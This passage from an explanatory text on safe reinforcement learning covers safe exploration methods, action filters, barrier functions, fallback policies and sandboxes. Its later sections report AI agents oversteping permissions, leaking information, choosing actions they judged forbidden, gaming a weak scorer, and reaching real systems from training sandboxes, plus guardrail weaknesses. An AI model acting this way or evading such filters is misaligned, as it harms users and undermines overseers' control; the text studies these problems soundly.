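Here n is the number of variables that describe the machine's state, T is the number of steps in an episode, C is the highest cost of a step, and σ is the size of the random disturbances. SBSRL subtracts Δ from the budget in advance. A policy that stays within the reduced budget in all the models does so in the close one, and therefore stays within the full budget on the real machine. This works without identifying which model is the close one.

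Drawing enough models to make a close one likely can take an enormous number. The theorem requires

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where δ is the allowed chance that no model is close, B limits how far the prior model may be wrong, and φ grows as ζ gets smaller. Take δ = 5%, B = 2 and φ = 3. For a machine with two state numbers, M is about 66,000. For one with four, it is about 1.5 billion.

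The reduction in the budget, Δ, can be just as demanding. With n = 4, T = 100, C = 1, σ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.001, Δ is 200, although an episode's cost can't exceed 100. Reducing Δ to 1 would require ζ to be 200 times smaller, which would increase M again. Vignola and colleagues describe their bound on M as a worst case and find that far fewer models are enough in practice.

With enough models, every policy SBSRL runs provably stays within the budget for expected cost, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the whole of learning. Learning also provably ends after finitely many episodes with a near-optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The safety proof assumes that the disturbances are normally distributed, that the designer knows B, and that at least one policy is safe by some margin in every model the prior knowledge allows. The second result needs further assumptions about smoothness.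 As with any limit on expected cost, a single episode can still go far over budget.

### SBSRL in simulation and on a race car

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole attached to a moving cart. They used 30 models and repeated each test five times. SBSRL met the limits in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model broke them in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did when ActSafe began with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

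These main tests used a faster variant of the algorithm in the proof. The variant drew a fresh random prediction at every step of a simulated run, as ActSafe does, instead of following one complete model throughout. A separate comparison included the version from the proof, which also had no violations.

For the hardware test, the researchers used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. The car received 60 commands a second, with delays, so the learner used recent measurements and commands as well as current ones, 45 numbers in all. A Gaussian process would have been too slow, so the researchers trained five neural networks to predict the car's motion. They set a limit on the energy the car could lose in collisions, which allowed light contact with the tyres, and required each policy to stay within that limit according to all five networks.

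A safe but mediocre policy first drove the car for 25,000 steps, about seven minutes, to provide training data. SBSRL then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It earned more reward than the initial policy and kept the average cost within budget throughout. A version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

In five more simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot, SBSRL again stayed within budget and earned more reward than SOOPER, an earlier safe method by some of the same researchers. The initial data for these tasks could come from an unsafe policy, so the safety results cover only what happened after that data was collected. The theorems do not apply to the versions that use neural networks.

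### When L is wrong

In the dial example, L was 2, and a lower bound of 0.6 at x = 0 certified every setting up to 0.3. If the true L is 4, the score at 0.3 could be as low as 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6. The learner would still treat that setting as safe, and might crash when it flew there.

Measurements can only give a lower bound on L. If two settings 0.1 apart have scores that differ by 0.15, L must be at least 1.5, but it could be larger. A learner that has flown only at settings between 0 and 0.3 can't rule out a sudden drop at 0.31 without flying there, and the certificate was supposed to show that this was safe beforehand. Someone therefore has to supply L from other knowledge, perhaps physics or experience with similar machines.

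A designer can choose a high value of L to be cautious. With L = 4, the bound of 0.6 certifies settings only up to 0.15, half as far as before, so the learner needs more measurements to cover the same range and may stop earlier. Murali and colleagues reused L = 0.08 from an artificial grid on the Martian terrain rather than deriving it from the terrain. The learner made no unsafe moves in that test, which is encouraging, but the theorem covers the test only if 0.08 was high enough.

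The modified SafeOpt for the quadrotor does not use L, but its Gaussian process makes a similar assumption. Berkenkamp and colleagues had to specify how quickly performance could change as the gains changed. They chose settings under which a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain could make a large difference, and they note that more cautious assumptions require more experiments. SBSRL needs B for the same reason. Vignola and colleagues say that no policy can be certified as safe without some assumption about how the machine behaves. This is the problem of the two unlabelled doors, and these methods address it as Plaut and colleagues' learner does, by assuming that similar cases have similar results.

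### Safe regions the learner can't reach

Suppose every setting on the dial from 0 to 0.8 is safe, those between 0.8 and 0.9 crash the drone, and those from 0.9 to 2 are safe again and include the best one. SafeOpt will never find the best setting, because it can't cross an unsafe gap, however narrow. If a measurement at 0.7 could certify 0.95 as safe, it would also certify every setting in between, including those that crash the drone, which a valid L rules out.

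The gap can stop the learner even if every point in it is safe. If the score falls to 0.05 at one point and the learner can determine scores only to within 0.1, it can't certify that point or reach anything beyond it. More precise measurements could let it certify the point and continue. Vignola and colleagues describe the same effect for whole policies, where requiring a larger safety margin can split one safe region into several.

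For this reason, the proofs guarantee only the best result the learner can safely reach from its starting point. A learner can meet this guarantee and still end up with a poor policy. A second starting point beyond the gap would help, but somebody must already know it is safe.

The model has a similar limitation, because all its data come from inside the safe set. SBSRL stops when it can't safely learn anything else important. At that point, the model's predictions are accurate for every policy SBSRL has certified, but they may still be very uncertain for other policies.

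### Surroundings that change

The proofs also assume that the safety measure, or the way the machine moves, does not change over time. SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP rely on this assumption when they combine each new pair of bounds with all the earlier ones, so that a lower bound never falls and a location certified as safe stays certified.

This is dangerous on a drone whose motors wear out. Suppose the true score at 0.3 is 0.45 when the learner certifies a lower bound of 0.4, and wear reduces the score by 0.1 a week. After five weeks the setting is unsafe, but the old bound still certifies it. A designer who knew the maximum rate of wear could subtract 0.1 from old bounds each week, and this certificate would then expire after four weeks unless new flights renewed it. Someone must also supply that rate beforehand.

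Changes the learner can observe are easier to handle. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016) treat conditions such as the drone's flying speed as an extra input to the Gaussian process. Results at one speed then help certify settings at similar speeds, but the learner doesn't assume that a setting safe at low speed is also safe at high speed.

### Problems with many dimensions

The quadrotor had two gains with about 100 possible values each, giving 10,000 combinations. A controller with six gains at the same resolution would have a trillion. The algorithm has to compute bounds for these combinations, and each measurement certifies only a small neighbourhood as safe, so the number of experiments can also grow quickly. SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP have the same problem because they keep bounds for every location on their grids.

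Neural networks handle many dimensions better, so Vignola and colleagues used them for the race car. But their proof holds only if at least one of the five networks models the real car closely everywhere, and training them all on the same seven minutes of driving doesn't guarantee this. If all five underestimate how far the car slides on a part of the track it has never visited, they will all predict that a dangerous policy is safe.

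## Checking each action before it is taken

SBSRL checks a whole policy before each episode, whereas an action filter checks each action just before the machine carries it out. The learner proposes an action, and the filter passes, alters or replaces it. The learner can be any program, even one that proposes actions at random, because safety depends on the filter.

The person who blocked catastrophic moves in the Atari games acted as a filter of this kind. A program can do the same job sixty times a second without breaks, but it needs a way to identify dangerous actions. Engineers can write rules for this, or the program can learn it from data.

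### Shields built from written rules

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a filter called a shield from two things that engineers supply beforehand. One is a set of rules, such as "the tank never overflows", written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. The other is a rough model of the surroundings that lists everything that might happen after each action, without probabilities.

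One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. Nobody knows in advance which way of filling the tank uses the least energy, so a learner looks for it within these rules.

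As well as closing the valve when the tank is nearly full, the shield must forbid opening it above 93 litres. If the learner opened it at 94 litres, another 6 could flow in before it could close again, filling the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because 3 litres may drain away before a closed valve can open again.

A program computes these thresholds by treating the problem as a game against the surroundings. It marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state from which the surroundings could force the system into a marked one, whatever the system did, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

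Designers can put a shield before or after the learner. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the learner lets safe proposed actions through and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. The learner can also rank several actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system never breaks the rules as long as its environment does only what the model allows. This holds from the first action onwards, however badly the learner behaves. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a breach in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far. They also demonstrate shields on several learning problems, but the safety claim comes from the proof.

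The model can leave out anything irrelevant to the rules, so the amount of computation depends on the rules and the rough model rather than on the whole machine. The tank's shield, for instance, needs no information about the heater. But the model must include everything the water might do.

### Correcting an action by arithmetic

Engineers can't always write such a model by hand. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted a filter for machines such as data-centre cooling systems, where the controls can take any value in a range and past records are available. Their filter, which they call a safety layer, learns from single steps in those records how each control affects a measurement that must stay below a limit. It predicts

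next measurement = current measurement + g · a,

where a is the list of control settings and g gives the effect of each control in the present state. A small neural network computes g.

Suppose a learner saves power by slowing two fans. Slowing the first by one unit raises the temperature by 3 degrees, and slowing the second by one unit raises it by 4. The temperature is 24 degrees and the limit is 26. The learner proposes slowing both fans by one unit, which would bring the temperature to 24 + 3 + 4 = 31, 5 degrees too high. The filter finds the smallest change to the proposal that meets the limit. It divides the excess by the sum of the squared effects, 5/(3² + 4²) = 0.2, then multiplies each fan's effect by 0.2 and subtracts the result from that fan's proposed slowdown. The first fan slows by 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 units and the second by 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2, so the predicted temperature is 26.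 If the proposal had been within the limit, the filter would have left it unchanged.

This shortcut assumes that at most one limit matters at a time, as when a robot is near one wall of a room. In a corner, correcting for one wall could push the robot into the other, though Dalal and colleagues did not see this happen in their tests.

The researchers tested the filter on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, each surrounded by walls it must not touch. The filter began correcting slightly before the object reached a wall, since a moving object can't always stop in one step. After each training episode, they ran a test episode and counted violations. With the filter, there were none in any of the ten runs of each task. Without it, many episodes ended at a wall. Penalties for going near the walls didn't solve this at any of the six distances the researchers tried.

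The filter also made learning faster. Touching a wall ended the episode, so agents without the filter seldom got far enough to find the target. In the two spaceship tasks, only the agent with the filter learned to reach it.

Those zeros exclude some limit violations that occurred while collecting data to train the filter. Dalal and colleagues first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, stopping an episode whenever it crossed a limit. They compare this to a plant where a cautious backup controller takes over at a temperature set safely below the dangerous one. Without such a margin, the training data would have to come from elsewhere.

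The training data also affected how well the filter worked. A network trained on episodes that each repeated a single random action predicted the measurements more accurately than one trained on a new random action at every step. Unexpectedly, the filter built on the more accurate network worked less well, so prediction error would have been a poor basis for choosing between the two filters.

### Slowing down near a boundary

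The fan filter intervenes only when the next step would cross the limit. A filter based on a *control barrier function* restricts actions earlier, and more tightly as the limit gets closer. The function, B, is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast B can fall, in proportion to B's current value.

For a robot approaching a wall, B can be the distance to the wall. Suppose that distance may shrink by at most 20% per step. A robot 10 metres away may then move up to 2 metres closer, and a robot 1 metre away only 0.2 metres. At 10 metres, the filter allows a proposed move of 1.5 metres but reduces a proposed move of 3 metres to 2. A robot that starts 10 metres away and always moves as far as allowed is still 1.07 metres from the wall after ten steps and 0.12 metres after twenty, and it never reaches the wall.

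Real machines move continuously, so engineers state the rule as a limit on speed:

rate of change of B ≥ −γ × B.

With γ = 0.2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 10 metres away. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed this approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. They define safety as never leaving a set of states after starting inside it, and show how to combine that requirement with a controller's performance goals. The usual filter, described in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), replaces the proposed control with the nearest one that meets the condition. For many machines, finding that control is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

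Plain distance works as a barrier only if the robot can change its speed at once. A heavy robot can't, because its motors control its acceleration. Suppose it is 1 metre from the wall and moving towards it at 5 metres a second, and its brakes can slow it by 4 metres a second every second. It needs 5²/(2 × 4), or about 3.1 metres, to stop, so no action can prevent the crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a filter can't enforce the condition where the control has no direct effect on how B changes, and points to more elaborate barrier functions for those cases. One option here is to define B as the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop, so that the filter starts braking in time.

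A filter can also run out of permitted actions because the safety condition requires more than the motors or brakes can deliver. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that establish beforehand, for machines with linear equations of motion, whether the filter will always have a permitted action within a region. The paper applies the tests to a simple moving mass and an aircraft. Choosing B therefore requires much of the knowledge that the method is supposed to apply, including how fast the machine can stop.

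### Handing over to a recovery policy

Some dangers are hard to express as a distance or a temperature. A robot arm that works from camera images, for example, may have no formula for "about to knock something over". *Recovery RL* (2020) handles such cases by learning a task policy, which pursues only the task reward, and a recovery policy, which takes over when a violation is likely and steers the robot back to safety. Before the task policy starts to learn, the method learns from recorded data which situations lead to violations.

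The method did better than the best of five earlier methods on all six simulated problems, which included handling objects and navigating from images. Its balance between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better in simulation, and about 3 times better on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using images. The earlier methods may have struggled mostly because all five used a single policy both to pursue reward and to limit violations. The new method still allows some violations, and the recorded data must contain enough dangerous situations for the robot to recognise new ones.

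### SOOPER

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, also let a second policy take over, but decide when to do so by keeping an account of cost. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a fallback policy that is safe but unambitious, perhaps trained in a simulator or from old records. Before each action, the filter adds two numbers:

cost so far in this episode + pessimistic cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy.

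If the sum is below the budget, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action.

Suppose the budget is 25, and ignore discounting. The cost so far is 18, and the proposed action followed by the fallback policy would add at most 5. The filter passes the action because the total would be at most 23. The action adds 2, bringing the total to 20. The learner then proposes a riskier action with a pessimistic cost of 6. That could bring the total to 26, so the filter calls the fallback policy instead. The earlier check already allowed for this. The action used 2 of the 5 units, so the fallback policy will add at most 3, for a total of at most 23. The filter approves an action only if switching to the fallback policy immediately afterwards would keep the total within budget.

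All these future costs are averages, so the limit is an ordinary cost budget.

SOOPER makes the estimate pessimistic by using its best model and adding a penalty for model uncertainty to the cost of every step, which avoids a search for the worst plausible model. Unfamiliar actions therefore have a high estimated cost until the data show otherwise.

### Why planning stops at the fallback

SOOPER's learner practises in its own model of the machine. A practice episode ends as soon as the learner proposes an action that would trigger the fallback policy. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from that point.

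Imagine a race car that can take different routes to its goal. A fast line close to some tyres would earn a reward of 100, but the filter would block it near the start, and the fallback policy would take over and earn 40. A slower route would earn 70 without triggering the fallback. If the learner practised without the filter, it would always choose the fast line, and would then get 40 on the real track. If each practice run instead ends with a reward of 40 when the filter blocks an action, the learner chooses the route worth 70.

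The size of the final reward also matters. If it were zero, the learner would prefer a route worth 10 to one that ended in a handover worth 40. Wendl and colleagues note that earlier methods left the designer to tune this number.

Ending the episode also removes the budget as a separate constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning method can do the training. A bonus for model uncertainty encourages the learner to gather useful data. Similar curiosity rewards drew other learners to hazards, but here the filter checks each action before the machine takes it. As the data accumulate, the uncertainty charge shrinks, and the filter may eventually allow the fast line.

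### What SOOPER achieved, and what it assumes

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies on simulated machines, then changed how the machines behaved to imitate the gap between a simulator and reality. Across five tasks, with five runs each, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning. Its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the budget. SOOPER also stayed within the budget in a task where its only input was camera images of a pole on a cart, and in one where the fallback policy was learned from 2 million recorded steps.

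They also trained a remote-controlled race car on much the same task as SBSRL's, again sending it 60 commands a second. In five runs, SOOPER ended with about twice the fallback policy's reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout.

The accompanying theorem shows that, with a probability the designer can choose, average cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning and average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The conditions are demanding. As with SBSRL, disturbances must be normally distributed and the designer must know certain limits on the machine's behaviour beforehand. The model's error bounds must also be valid everywhere. The experiments measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, which does not guarantee valid error bounds.

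Most of all, the theorem requires a very good fallback policy. The policy must keep within the budget in every model that is plausible at the start and, from every state, incur no more cost than the best policy that respects the budget. A policy trained to drive slowly around tyres may never have been in a skid, so it may recover from one poorly. The learner is more likely to need it in a skid than on the slow route it was trained for.

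Wendl and colleagues list two open problems: handling limits that must hold with high probability in particular states, and learning without a reset after each episode.

### When the model behind the filter is wrong

A filter checks the consequences its model predicts, so it can allow an unsafe action if the model is wrong. If the water tank's inlet sometimes delivers 3 litres a second instead of 2, the shield still allows the valve to open when the tank holds 93 litres. In the three seconds before the valve can close, 9 litres may flow in and overflow the tank.

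The shield may become useless after an observation that the model rules out, because it then has nothing left to enforce and may permit any action. When Alshiekh and colleagues build the tank's game, they count every departure from the model as a win for the system, since the shield has to work only in worlds that fit the model. A careful designer would have the machine switch to a fallback policy after such an observation.

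Barrier filters tolerate some errors better than others. If the robot moves 30% of the remaining distance to the wall at each step instead of the intended 20%, it still never reaches the wall. But suppose its sensor always reads 0.3 metres too far. The robot starts 10 metres away, measures 10.3 metres and moves 20% of the measured distance at each step. After 16 steps the reading is 0.29 metres and the robot has hit the wall. Subtracting 0.3 metres from every reading would prevent this, if somebody knew the size of the error. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to machines whose behaviour deviates from the equations.

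### When the filter is too cautious

A more cautious filter protects better against errors, but it slows the system down or reduces its reward. A robot that starts 10 metres from the wall and has to dock 5 centimetres from it needs 24 steps with the 20% rule and 104 with a 5% rule.

SOOPER's theorem shows how far caution can go. It sets the charge for each unit of model uncertainty at

C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ,

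where n is the number of values that describe the machine's state, β sets the width of the model's error bounds and σ is the size of the random disturbances. C is the highest cost of a step, or another constant if that is larger. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the charge is 5,940. Even if the model's uncertainty were only a hundredth of the size of the disturbances, every step would carry a charge of about 6, although its real cost can't exceed 1. A budget of 25 would be gone in five steps. The filter would refuse almost everything the learner proposed.

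A filter that rejects too many actions can also stay too strict. If the fallback policy chooses every action, the new data come only from states that policy visits, and the model stays uncertain about the rest.

### Taking the filter away

A learner can train for months without an accident while a filter blocks its unsafe actions, and still be dangerous when the filter is removed, because it has no data on what those actions would have done.

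Suppose the cliff walker trains with a shield that removes every step over the edge from its list of moves. Its estimates again start at zero, and by the end of training the estimate for every permitted move from the start square is negative. The estimate for the forbidden step is still zero, which makes it the highest, so if someone switches the shield off, the walker will step off the cliff on its first move.

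If the shield is placed after the learner, the designer must decide what the learner records when the shield refuses a proposal. Suppose a car proposes to drive straight on towards a drop, the shield brakes instead, and braking earns 1 point. If the learner credits that point to driving straight on, training does not discourage it from proposing that again. If it records a penalty instead, it learns to avoid the refused proposals it has already made, but not the ones it hasn't. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after learning.

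There is some evidence that learners pick up the behaviour a filter enforces. In recordings of one spaceship task, Dalal and colleagues saw corrections become less frequent as the learner took over the manoeuvres that kept it off the walls. However, the learner could still make a rare mistake near a wall, which the filter was there to prevent. SOOPER's results also describe the learner and its filter together. Its learner trains with a fallback that ends any risky attempt, so removing the fallback would change the problem it learned to solve.

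### Predictive guardrails for language-model agents

Language-model agents send messages, edit files and operate machines, and nobody has equations that predict the consequences of these actions. Some developers therefore use a language model within the filter to predict what might follow from a proposed action and report any risk.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agents. Each agent worked under three conditions: with no predictions, with a prediction tool it could consult or ignore, and with a forced check that blocked risky actions and prompted the agent to revise them. In the main comparison, the same model served as agent and predictor. The tests covered office-style digital workflows and simulated household tasks.

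The table compares results without predictions to results with the forced check. The workflow scores run from 0 to 100, and the safety score falls when an agent oversteps its permissions or leaks information. The last column gives the share of household runs that completed the task and that the benchmark confirmed as safe.

| Agent | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Safe household success |
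|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The forced check raised the workflow safety score for all four agents, but in the household tasks it increased confirmed safe successes only for Gemini. The check used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

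Optional advice had less effect. In the workflows, agents consulted the tool in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0% to 20%. In one run, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published its material without checking further.

One problem is that the predictions miss risks. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs and found that they often had high accuracy despite missing risks. If 10 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never warns is 90% accurate but useless as a filter. Several models also found fewer of the risks more than one action ahead.

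The researchers then tampered with the predictions that Qwen received. When they replaced the explanations with unrelated text but kept the verdict on each action, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. So the explanations weren't what made the agent safer. When they reversed the verdicts, so that the check blocked actions that looked safe and allowed ones that looked risky, the safety score reached 90.1 while completion dropped to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score. Trying each action in a copy first gave the researchers better evidence, but some later actions in the same runs were still unsafe.

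### Judging an action forbidden and choosing it anyway

Letting an agent filter its own actions would be simpler, but it works only if the agent doesn't take actions it recognises as forbidden. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Says Block, Still Acts*. They gave three open-weight models scenarios in a simulated workspace, where a policy on matters such as consent or approval ruled out an action that was technically possible. In one version of each scenario, the model judged whether to allow or block the action. In the other, it chose its next action from several options.

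In 16 of 60 test scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly judged the action forbidden but still preferred it. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. The test measured preference by the probability each model gave to each option, and no agent carried out the actions.

Chen and colleagues found evidence against one explanation, that the model loses track of the rule by the time it chooses. They trained a simple classifier to read "safe" or "unsafe" from the model's internal activity while it was judging, then applied the classifier unchanged to the activity while the model was choosing. Its best score in each model was between 0.76 and 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the information was still present when the model chose.

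However, the model's internal judgement had little influence on its choice. The researchers found one change to the internal activity that reliably pushed the judgement towards "block", and another that pushed the choice away from the forbidden action. At equal strength, the first had only 1% to 4% as much effect on the choice as the second, and in Gemma it pushed the choice slightly towards the forbidden action. Writing "BLOCK" into the prompt before the model chose worked far better. A verdict in the text seems to affect the choice much more than the internal state that produces such a verdict.

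The model's judgement was right in all 111 cases of disagreement. A separate program with the power to block actions based on that judgement would have stopped all 111 actions without any improvement to the model. However, it would still let through any forbidden action that the model judged acceptable.

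## Exploring in copies and keeping actions reversible

No filter stops every bad action, so designers can also reduce the damage a bad action does. They can let the system explore in a simulator or an isolated copy, where a crash destroys nothing of value, and train it to prefer actions it can undo.

### What a copy has to get right

A simulator is a program that computes what would happen after each action. A sandbox is a working copy of a computer system that is cut off from the original, such as a copy of a web shop with invented customers. A drone can crash ten thousand times in a simulator without damaging a real drone, and an agent can delete every order in the copied shop without affecting real customers.

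A copy can leave out many details, but it has to give the same result as the real system for every action the learner might try. A simulated warehouse can omit the writing on the boxes if the robot never reads it, but its floor needs the same grip as the real one. A copy of an online shop needs the same buttons, error messages and rules about who may change what. It also has to record harm, or the learner will treat deleting a customer's order as harmless.

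The fastest speed at which a robot can take a bend without sliding is roughly √(grip × 9.8 × radius) metres per second. If the simulator sets the grip at 0.8, the limit on a bend with a radius of 2 metres is about 4.0 metres per second. If the real grip is 0.6, the true limit is about 3.4. A robot that corners at 2 metres per second stays below both limits, so testing it wouldn't reveal the error. But if training rewards speed, the robot learns to corner at the simulator's limit, and it slides the first time it takes the bend in reality.

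Training also exploits random errors in a simulator. Suppose 100 policies would each earn 50 points in reality, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. The best simulated score will average about 62.5, because the policy with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favor. With 10,000 policies, the best simulated score will average about 69, while that policy's real score is still 50. More training in a flawed simulator can therefore widen the gap between simulated and real performance.

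One remedy is to vary the copy. If the grip changes from run to run between 0.5 and 0.9, and the robot has to stay on the track every time, it learns to corner at no more than 3.1 metres per second. That is safe on the real floor, though slower than necessary. The robot still fails on a wet floor with a grip of 0.3, where the limit is 2.4 metres per second, because the training range didn't include such a floor. The designer therefore still has to know the range beforehand. A policy trained in a rough copy can also serve as a starting point rather than the final policy, like Wendl and colleagues' fallback policies.

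### Copies for language-model agents

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes how to train an agent to carry out tasks in a web browser, such as changing the mailing address on an account. An agent that learns by trial and error will try actions its designers did not expect, and it may try them thousands of times. Verma therefore rules out trial-and-error learning on the live site and moves the agent closer to it only in stages.

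| Stage | What the agent works with | Irreversible actions? | Does a person confirm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | Recorded sessions | No | No |
| Learning which of two actions is better | Logs and verdicts from a guardrail | No | No |
| Learning by trial | Isolated copy or stand-in servers | No | No |
| Final tests | Dry run, without real effects | No | Maybe |
| Live use | The real system | Only within limits on scope and rate | Yes, for risky actions |

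This working rule does not come from an experiment. It sensibly moves all the trial and error to a stage where the agent can't do irreversible harm, but the agent then reaches the live system with only the experience the copy could give it.

Verma warns of two mismatches. The scoring program may check that the agent submitted a form but not check the address on it, so the agent learns to submit forms with any address. The live server may also require commands in a different format from the one used in training, so that every command fails even after perfect training. Verma advises running one real request from start to finish before release.

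A wrong format shows up quickly, but an action that works in both the copy and the live site is harder to catch if it has an extra effect in one of them. Pressing "save" might only update a record in the copy, while on the live site it also emails the customer. An agent that learned to save after every small change would then send many emails, and a single test request might not show the problem.

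The copy also has to stay isolated. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing reached real outside systems, and the company told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It paused training of its most advanced models in the summer, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and again in September. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

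### Exploring before the task starts

Language-model agents often explore too little. They act on habits from training without checking whether those habits suit their current environment. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures this by listing checkpoints for each environment, such as places, objects and actions that work, and calculating the share an agent discovers, called its coverage.

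Agents had up to 100 steps and no task in three simulated environments: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 28.5% coverage, which dropped to 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only finished tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, reached 89.5%.

Ye and colleagues then changed the training so that for every five attempts at a task, the agent made one attempt with no task and was rewarded for its coverage. In use, the agent first explores and summarizes what it found, then receives the task along with the summary. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

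| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, straight to the task | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, straight to the task | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Tasks only | 68.4 | 67.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Exploration only | 39.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Both | 70.9 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Exploring first helped only the agents that had practised exploring. The others did worse with an incomplete summary than with none. In a separate test, a summary based on ten steps of exploration made the agent that received it less successful, whichever agent had explored.

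Even when the agent went straight to the task, it kept more than half of the improvement over task-only training. Records of failed attempts suggest that this is because agents with both kinds of training repeated fewer actions and recovered from more errors. Their repetition rate was 24.9% and their recovery rate was 20.1%, while agents trained only on tasks had a repetition rate of 63.4% and never recovered from an error. When the researchers moved objects, changed what actions required and added distractions in the household, the agent that had both kinds of training and explored first had the highest success rate and the smallest drop in performance.

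None of this makes exploration safe, because the coverage reward doesn't penalize harm. Opening every cupboard in a simulated kitchen is harmless, but an agent that thoroughly explores a real customer's account might press the button that closes it. It would be safer to explore in a copy and use the summary in the real system, although the summary will then contain whatever mistakes the copy does.

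### Learning to reset

A robot learning in the real world needs a way to start again after each attempt, and usually a person resets everything. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) had the learner do this itself by training a forward policy to attempt the task alongside a reset policy to return the robot to its starting condition. The reset policy earns more reward the closer the robot gets to that condition.

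The reset policy also makes the learner more cautious. Before the forward policy takes an action, the program estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If a reset earns 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, this estimate is roughly the chance of getting back. When the estimate is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. This check is an action filter whose fallback policy is still learning. Unlike the rover's test for returnable ground, it doesn't need an exact model of where each move leads.

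Several networks make the estimate, because a single one can be badly wrong in a new situation. The program can use their lowest, average or highest estimate. In a small grid, rules based on the lowest and the average failed to solve the task at high thresholds, while one based on the highest still explored well. In larger simulated tasks, the choice made little difference.

If the reset policy fails a set number of times, a person steps in. Eysenbach and colleagues measured success mainly by how rarely this happened:

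- A simulated arm pushing a puck reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets, although it learned somewhat more slowly.
- A simulated cheetah running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many, and ended with a higher reward, since it spent less time stuck at the bottom.
- In the small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training.

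Resetting also gave the learner more practice. In a task that involved swinging a ball into a cup, a learner that never reset would catch the ball once, then hold on to it for the reward, and it didn't learn to catch the ball from below the cup. The learner with a reset policy dropped the ball after each success and tried again.

These results come only from simulation, and the figures are medians over the runs that solved the task, which in most experiments was every run. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent the first accident and that it treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach.

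A reset is judged only by what the designer measures. The cheetah's reset reward depended on its distance from the start, whether it was standing and how much effort it used. Under the same reward, a robot that knocked over a vase on its way out would still count as reset after walking back.

### Measuring what an action puts out of reach

To include the vase without listing every object that might break, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise a learner for the situations it can no longer bring about. The penalty is

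(1/N) × the sum, over all states s, of max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0).

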